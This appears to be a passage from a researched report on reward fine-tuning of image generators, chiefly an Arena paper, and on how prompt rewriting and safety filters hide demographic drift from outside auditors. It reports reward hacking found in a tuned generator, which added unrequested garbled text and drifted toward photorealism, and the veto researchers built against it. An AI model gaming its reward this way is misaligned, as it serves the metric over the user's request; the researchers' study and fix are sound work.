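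### Arena's training on 5 million votes

The company Arena runs a public leaderboard on which people choose between images from two unnamed generators. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Arena, gives a much fuller account of current reward fine-tuning. It describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes from the leaderboard, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators.

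The leaderboard includes products from most of the large developers. In September 2026, Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 1261, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro 1258, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro 1191, Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 Max 1162 and Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 1151. These scores show how often people preferred each product's images, not whether its developer trained it on preferences. ByteDance researchers helped develop DanceGRPO, a published training method, but that alone doesn't establish that Seedream uses it.

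Ban's team tuned two open-weight generators, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4. They combined the preference reward with two others, both based on yes-or-no questions that a vision-language model answers about each image. One checks that everything requested in the prompt appears in the image. The other penalises unrequested additions, but only when the prompt calls for a strict reading.

After a first round of training on FLUX.2 [dev], the team examined 205 failures and found two recurring kinds of reward hacking. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it drifted towards photographic realism when the prompt specified another style. They responded with a veto:

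new preference score = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the image's preference score relative to the batch average, and v is 1 if a detector finds either fault and 0 otherwise. If an image is flagged, a score of 1.5 drops to 0, but a score of −0.5 doesn't change. Avoiding the faults earns no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by passing the detector's check. When the team gave a bonus instead, an AI judge preferred the tuned generator's images to the base model's 53% of the time, compared with 63% with the veto.

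The final version of FLUX.2 [dev] uses the average of the weights from training with and without the veto. It scored 1202 on the leaderboard, compared with 1133 for the base model, so people should prefer its images to the base model's about 60% of the time. Training on the preference reward alone had brought almost no overall improvement and made the images less faithful to their prompts.

Ban and colleagues report no measure of demographics or harm. Their search for reward hacking was unlikely to reveal demographic drift, because they looked for faults in individual images and did not examine the mix of people across many images.

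The experiment's demographic effect is hard to guess for two reasons. First, the team removed short, underspecified prompts from the training set, so the generator probably had little direct training on prompts like "a photo of a doctor". But longer prompts can also leave gender or race open, and what the generator learns from them may carry over to short ones. Second, for the comparisons with the base model, a language model expanded each prompt before either version generated an image. If the expansion specified the person's gender, both versions would produce that gender, and the comparison would not show a change in the gender they produce by default.

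Arena could measure drift with little extra work. It already has the base model, and its training produces 24 images for every prompt, so it would only need to run the base and tuned models on neutral prompts and label the people in the images. Outsiders could do something similar, because the recipe also works with the public PickScore model and Ban's team plans to release 1,000 training prompts. PickScore raised the share of women in one video generator and made many images more sexual under noise optimisation, so the test should measure both gender and sexual content. But Black Forest Labs may have tuned the base model, FLUX.2 [dev], on preferences before releasing it. If so, the test would capture only the effect of the additional tuning.

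### Why an outside audit can't isolate the tuning

Many products rewrite the user's prompt before the generator receives it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) studied this step in DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. Users typically can't turn the rewriting off. The three systems returned the rewritten prompts through their APIs, but the ordinary websites don't show them.

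Urman's team separated the effect of prompt rewriting from that of the image generator by giving two open generators both the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions. Rewriting added kangaroos and the outback to pictures of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones to pictures of the UK. The generators' own biases can't explain these additions, since the same generator produced images from both versions. India was a partial exception, because the generators added clichés such as bindis even without rewriting. The experiment tested national stereotypes in four English-speaking settings. It did not test race or gender, though a rewriter could just as easily add "female" to "doctor".

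Prompt rewriting can hide demographic drift, especially if reward fine-tuning makes the generator follow prompts better. Suppose a rewriter adds "female" to 30% of prompts for a doctor. Before tuning, the generator draws a woman for 80% of the rewritten prompts and 20% of the rest. After tuning, it draws a woman for 100% of the rewritten prompts but only 10% of the rest. The overall share of women barely changes, from 38% to 37%, even though the share for unchanged prompts has halved.

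| Share of women | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 20% | 10% |
| After rewriting | 38% | 37% |

Tuning has halved the share of women in the generator's default output, but the share in the product's output has fallen by only one point, to 37%. An outside auditor normally sees only that 37% and can't work out from it the product's earlier share or the generator's share before and after tuning.

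Filters can also change the demographic mix of the images if they block pictures of women more often than pictures of men. Urman and colleagues found that DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 disproportionately refused political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries, so an audit may be missing more images for some countries than for others.

Products handle harmful prompts differently, which complicates comparisons. In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, 52% of results from Google's Nano Banana Pro were safe on the T2ISafety benchmark, compared with 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. XSafeAI says Nano Banana Pro alters prompts to make the images safer, while Seedream either blocks a request or lets harmful content through. The 12-point gap could come from those safeguards, the training data or any stage of tuning.

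Removing the filters doesn't make different generators directly comparable. Leng and colleagues turned off all external safeguards on seven open models and gave them harmful prompts in Chinese. Two Stable Diffusion models produced no unsafe images, but only because they couldn't understand Chinese. When the team used sexual prompts that didn't specify gender, women made up 56% of the people depicted by Janus and 18% of those depicted by the related Janus Pro. Even within one family of models, a large demographic difference can't be traced to reward fine-tuning without knowing what else changed.

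Auditors can also lose the access they have. Urman's team had planned to include xAI's image generator, but xAI stopped providing the rewritten prompts.

### Figures that would allow the comparison

A developer could publish all four shares in the table above without releasing any weights. It would need the version of the generator saved immediately before reward fine-tuning, because using an earlier one would mix in the effects of other training. Both versions should be run with the same prompts and sampler settings, with the filters off. With about 1,000 images for each of the four shares, the margin of error on the difference between versions would be about three percentage points for the table's first row and four for the second.

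The developer should report each group's share for every prompt as well as the overall average, and the classifier's error rates on images from both versions. The addendum's gender figures show why the average isn't enough. Reporting how many images of each group the filters then removed would connect these results to what users see.

OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 reports most of what is needed to show whether reward fine-tuning made the generator more likely to produce harmful images. It lacks the rate at which the version before reward fine-tuning produced such images, measured before filtering and separately for pictures of women and men.

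Developers would also have to name the rewards and their exact versions, since HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 moved the same video generator's gender balance in opposite directions. If a developer combined several rewards, as Arena did, comparing the generator before and after tuning would show only their combined effect. Finding out which reward was responsible would take further training runs, each leaving out one reward.
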